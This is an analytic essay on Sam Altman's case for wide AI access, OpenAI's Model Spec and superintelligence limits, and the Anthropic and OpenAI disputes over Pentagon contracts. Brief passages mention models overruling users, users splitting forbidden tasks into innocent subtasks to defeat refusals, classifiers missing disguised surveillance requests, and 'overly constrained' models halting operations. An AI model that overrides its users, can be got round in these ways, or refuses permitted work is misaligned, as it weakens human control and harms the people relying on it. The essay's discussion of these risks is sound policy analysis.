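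Altman contrasted his position with the view that a single lab should control AI and distribute the benefits because AI is dangerous, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. The reply is fair as far as it goes, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator that could test AI models and block or reverse their release, which would not give any lab a monopoly. Three weeks earlier, Altman had also backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. The two still seem to disagree, mostly about how much power a regulator should have over releases and how much ordinary misuse to tolerate.

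On 29 October OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

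A model that uses its own judgment can end up overruling the user. To prevent this, the new Spec lets the model raise a concern but leaves the decision to the user. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not substitute its prediction of what she would eventually decide for her actual decision.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same chain of command and red lines. One change gives users slightly more control by letting them override a formerly top-level rule that models should limit and report the side effects of their actions. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though it may make little practical difference. He welcomed a new section requiring models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence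 that they are misaligned.

A month later, the proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman went well beyond rules about behavior. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

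Such limits would reduce what users could get, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's promise of "unlimited genius". But if they also covered the models that AI companies keep for themselves, they would increase individuals' relative power by holding back whoever has the best systems. Empowerment and safety conflict in the essay, but under the proposal, people who can do more with AI's help could safely live alongside more capable AI, so the limit would rise as individuals became more capable.

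### Whether people would stay in control

When the essay appeared, Mowshowitz objected that it never mentions the possibility of losing control of AI, even to dismiss it. Altman places AGI in a line of tools from electricity to the internet. Mowshowitz replied that AI is already turning from a tool into an agent, and that agents smarter and faster than people will compete with them. That makes it unclear how people would stay in charge, even if everyone had a genius to direct. A person, company or country that insisted on making its own decisions would lose out to rivals that left theirs to the AI. People might also set their geniuses to fight one another.

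He also complained that the essay treats safety as an obstacle. It mentions safety as a source of unpopular decisions in the same sentence as its warning about authoritarian surveillance, which gives the impression that caution helps authoritarians.

Mowshowitz is right about the omission, since the only "loss of autonomy" in the essay is one that governments inflict on their people. But the objection no longer applies to OpenAI's current position, because the November proposal is largely about loss of control. He is less fair when he assumes the unpopular decisions would be to press ahead against the public's wishes. Altman wrote of "limitations related to AGI safety", which more naturally means restrictions on what OpenAI offers, and the company has since imposed some.

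The essay's idea of a balance between safety and user control contains a mistake, because users can control a model only if it is controllable. Research that makes models follow instructions and accept correction is safety work, and it also gives users more control. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been dangerous, and it would also have served its users poorly. Safety and user control do conflict over misuse, where the model does exactly what its user wants and someone else gets hurt.

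### If attack is easier than defense

One commenter on LessWrong argued that if alignment succeeds and everyone has an extremely powerful assistant that does what its owner asks, the world would be very unstable, because attacking is much easier than defending. Human bodies are fragile, and an assistant could design a virus to attack them. Human minds might be just as vulnerable to manipulation.

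The commenter argued that training the assistants to refuse would not be enough, because a determined user could split a forbidden project into harmless-looking subtasks or use the assistant to build another one without restrictions. Something would therefore have to police how everyone uses their assistants. But every stable arrangement the commenter could think of looked authoritarian, the outcome Altman wants to avoid. Another commenter suggested that a single superintelligence might keep everyone safe while each person had their own assistant, though this would concentrate enormous power in one system.

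Wide access can make a catastrophe likely even when each user is very unlikely to cause one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a billion people have such an assistant and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63%. If defenses independently stop 99% of these attacks, the chance falls to about 1% a year, which still adds up to nearly 10% over a decade. Altman's point that people will mostly do good with AI does not help much here, because almost every user in this example is already harmless.

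Boaz Barak, one of the three OpenAI researchers who reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, made the case for liberty in *All Watched Over* (2026), which he wrote in July after discussing AGI with Altman. He stresses that the views are his own. Barak accepts that AI's risks are real and that scaling laws favor ever larger data centers, so he worries that power will concentrate by default in a few organizations or in the AI itself. But he points to a long history of governments citing threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but Barak argues that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it.

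He concludes that pursuing perfect safety would fail and would take away people's liberty. He wants something like the American system of checks and balances, so that no company, government or AI has a monopoly on intelligence. He also doesn't think a "safety conscious" lab could hold power for a while and then hand it back, since bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian regimes.

This is a good argument against trusting any single guardian, including the peacekeeping superintelligence. It is weaker against the claim that attack beats defense. The United States survived its spies and terrorists, and Americans could later regret the country's overreaction. Checks and balances also work largely by correcting mistakes after the fact, and an engineered pandemic might not leave time for that.

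There are options between the chaos and authoritarian policing that the commenters describe. Governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens without constantly watching everyone, and companies that make custom DNA can screen orders. Whether checks like these are enough depends on how much AI helps attackers. Barak wants people to be "empirical about both the risks and the efficacy of our methods".

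OpenAI proposes to make society more resilient, giving up some user empowerment if necessary. Altman wants defenses against new pathogens, and he wants to use AI quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Some users will still attack under this strategy, so its success depends on whether defenses are in place first.

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

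This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. It suggests that manual skill was a serious obstacle for beginners and that a chatbot's advice did not remove it. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either.

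The models in the trial are also well over a year old. If METR's doubling time is right, the length of software tasks that the best models can complete has grown more than tenfold since then. Progress on software may not carry over to laboratory work, but the trial still cannot show that current models are safe to give to everyone. It also did not test people who already had laboratory training.

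A more recent test under real conditions came in software. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The news leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

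By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This supports OpenAI's case for resilience and for giving defenders access to strong models. But it was a close call. Defenders had a head start because the people who found the flaws reported them, and some website owners protected themselves by temporarily blocking visitors. Five days without mass attacks is also a short record.

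The lesson may not carry over to biology. PHP's developers could offer a fix to every affected website at once, but a new vaccine took most of a year to reach the public in 2020, even with enormous effort, and people then had to be persuaded to take it. So defenses against an engineered pathogen would need to be ready before a model that could help someone make such a pathogen became widely available.

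## Whether empowering individuals guards against authoritarian control

The danger worth accepting for the sake of wide access depends on the alternative. In *Three Observations*, Altman says that trending towards individual empowerment is important as AGI gets closer. He describes "the other likely path we can see", in which authoritarian governments use AI "to control their population through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". He doesn't name any other outcomes, though the word "likely" allows for them.

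### An older argument about countries

Altman had made a similar argument seven months earlier in a Washington Post article, which *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or "nations or movements that don't share our values" would use it to entrench and expand their power, with "no third option."

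Altman wanted a US-led coalition to keep its lead in AI through better security, many more data centers and power plants, and rules on AI exports and foreign investment. He also wanted new international models for setting norms. Most of this would strengthen countries and companies, and individuals would gain because the coalition, if it won, would share AI's benefits.

In 2024 Altman described a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries, but in "Three Observations" the contest is between individuals and authoritarian governments. An American victory in the first contest would not settle the second, because an American government could also use AI to watch Americans. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* reports that he has kept using the 2024 version in appearances before Congress, and contrasts him with Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip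 exports.

The essay's warning combines three claims: that AI surveillance is a real danger, that wide access to AI would prevent it, and that no other outcome is likely. A reader can easily accept the first claim and doubt the other two.

### How cheap surveillance could become

Altman's own observation about falling prices helps explain why the danger of authoritarian control is real. Watching a whole population used to require an enormous staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers for about 16 million people.

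Suppose each of about 340 million Americans produces 10,000 tokens of messages, posts and purchase records a day. At GPT-4's launch price of $30 per million input tokens, having a model read all of it would have cost about $100 million a day. At one cent per million, the lowest list price in March 2026, it would cost $34,000 a day, or about $12 million a year. A model that cheap would make many mistakes, but it could pick out people for a better model to examine.

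A government would still need the data, but the US government can buy much of it. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that it can purchase detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. The tools for the authoritarian control Altman fears are therefore available to democracies too.

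### The Pentagon agreement

Amodei made that point on 26 February 2026, when the US military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks. He was refusing the Pentagon's demand that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, and he insisted on two exceptions.

One was mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. He thought these might one day be vital for defense, but he considered current models too unreliable. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence work.

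The Pentagon had threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before. It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

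The next day the Trump administration announced it was applying the label. A few hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far disagreed with each other. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found the designation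 reasonable and accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

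### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language OpenAI published on 28 February let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities.

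That left the gap Amodei had seen. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that weekend that the company could not protect against an agency buying commercial data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing".

On 2 March, after a widespread backlash, OpenAI published new language under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban explicitly covers tracking people with purchased data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not yet signed it.

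The amendment is a substantial improvement, since it covers the practice Amodei had used as his example. Still, the word "intentionally" could allow a search that has another stated purpose but incidentally includes Americans. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might read it as banning only what the law already bans. Before the amendment, Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that nobody could judge how firm the limits were without seeing the whole contract. OpenAI says it cannot publish the contract because the system is classified.

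OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. The models run only on cloud servers, behind what it calls a "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that detect and block forbidden requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work, and the company can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused.

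Mulligan argued that usage policies alone guarantee nothing, and she has a point, because Anthropic would also have had to find out about a violation before it could object. A classifier is much better at spotting a request to follow a named protester than one to merge two tables of phone locations. When a safeguard fails on a classified network, the public is unlikely to hear about it.

Altman admitted handling the deal badly, writing in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's muddled messages that week raised further questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

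### Who should decide

On 3 March Altman told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI about what the technology could do but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

Altman had defended this principle on X over the previous weekend. He said he believed in the democratic process and was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and voters.

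This argument is serious because Americans can vote out a president but not the head of OpenAI. If a company can refuse to help with surveillance because its chief executive has good values, a later chief executive with worse values can refuse to help with air defense. Altman also said he would be terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. He opposed Anthropic's designation, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

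Amodei accepts much of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions concerned broad areas of use. A company can refuse to sell a product for one purpose without commanding an army. Democracy also includes courts, legislatures and the freedom to turn down a customer, even an elected government. And if the law lags behind the technology, a promise to obey it offers limited protection.

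OpenAI does not fully defer to the government either, since it has red lines and its models can refuse tasks. It disagrees with Anthropic more about how a company should secure its limits than about whether a company may have them. The appeals court's worry about constrained models failing during an operation could also apply to OpenAI's safety stack.

The episode also shows that ordinary people had power without needing AI to make them more capable. Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. Some users campaigned for others to leave ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Employees had influence because OpenAI needed them, and customers had it because they could switch to a competitor. Employees' influence could shrink if AI replaces researchers, and customers' influence could shrink if one company pulls far ahead.

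### A data center in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's plans in the United Arab Emirates raise the same problem abroad. In May 2025 the company announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. It was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a program OpenAI presented as a way to spread AI built on democratic principles and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions.

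The obvious criticism is that the Emirates are themselves authoritarian. Hereditary rulers govern the country, political parties are illegal, and the state has jailed dissidents. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that undemocratic governments could seize data centers on their territory and use the AI in them for their own ends.

A defender could argue that the Emirates will buy computing from someone, and that an American operator can at least set conditions. That is a reasonable case for preferring American suppliers to Chinese ones, and it fits Altman's 2024 argument about countries. But an American supplier does not protect an Emirati dissident from her own government, even if it gives her access to an excellent chatbot.

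### Whether citizens' AI would protect them

Amodei also disputes the link between wide access and freedom. He argues that a government can build its own, stronger models regardless of which ones its citizens can use. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance.

Governments also have advantages that no chatbot can match, such as police, prisons and the power to demand records. If the authorities already know who attended a protest, giving the protesters better AI will not erase that information.

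China is the clearest counterexample to the essay's choice between individual empowerment and authoritarian control. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and the Chinese state runs one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. Wide access has not prevented surveillance there, though it is too early to rule out that access will eventually weaken the state's control.

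Access to AI can even help a government watch people. Someone who asks a chatbot about her health, debts and politics leaves a detailed record on a company's servers. Altman warned in a 2024 article that authoritarian regimes with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data. A model running on the user's own computer would leave no such record with a company, so the promise in "Three Observations" to open-source more was probably the essay's best protection against surveillance.

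A good reply on Altman's behalf is that citizens with capable tools are harder to control, and that they don't always need tools as good as the government's. Suppose a reporter at a small newspaper wants to know whether the local police have bought face-recognition software. An ordinary model can help her search 10,000 pages of purchasing records for the contract, even if the police have a better one. But she also needs a law that entitles her to the records, a newspaper free to print the story, and voters who can act on it. Access to AI can therefore do a lot to help people defend a democracy they already have, but much less to help them under a dictatorship.

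The other half of the reply is that concentrating AI for safety would create the power people fear. If a government allowed only a few supervised laboratories to run strong models, any later government with authoritarian aims would inherit that control. Boaz Barak argues in *All Watched Over* that developers have to account for the distribution of AI's power from the start, in how they build and deploy it. He supports training guardrails into models, but says that a model's personality is "never a substitute for our democratic process". That warning also applies to the Pentagon agreement, which Barak publicly defended and which relies partly on models refusing forbidden requests.

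Whether caution about AI helps authoritarians depends on the precaution. Mowshowitz complained that the essay implies caution does help them. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen does not let anyone read citizens' messages, and neither does protecting the model's parameters from theft. Altman himself asked for stronger security in 2024. But requiring people to register with the government before running a capable model would create a means of control. The essay does not distinguish between these kinds of precautions, so readers cannot tell from it which limits would help an authoritarian government.

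### From governments to companies

By 2026 Altman was also worried about companies holding the power. The Decoder interpreted the "ring of power" comparison he made that April as being about power struggles within the AI industry. Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman contrasted decentralized power with power held by "a small handful of companies".

In June, Altman and Pachocki said that companies, governments and individuals alike should not concentrate power. They also argued on safety grounds that if power is widely distributed, more of the world can help build defenses against AI's dangers.

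The change improves the argument, because a company can gain enormous power in a country that remains democratic. It is hard to know what caused the change. The dispute with the Pentagon may have made corporate power seem a more urgent concern, and the new version also suits OpenAI in its rivalry with Anthropic, which Altman has accused of wanting too much control over AI.

But OpenAI is itself one of the handful. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public whether it wanted their chatbots. It cites Altman's 2016 statement to The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to "elect representatives to a new governance board". Ten years later, the public does not elect anyone to OpenAI's board.

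OpenAI can reply that nobody has to use ChatGPT, that it faces strong competitors and that it wants democratic governments to make the key decisions. These things do limit its power, though its competitors mostly belong to the same small group of AI companies. Giving a billion people access to its models does not reduce that power much, because OpenAI still decides which models they get, what the models will refuse and when the terms change.

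Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about the Pentagon deal. He thought the amended language dealt with the gaps in the original, but TechRadar reported that he also believed nobody's safety should depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.
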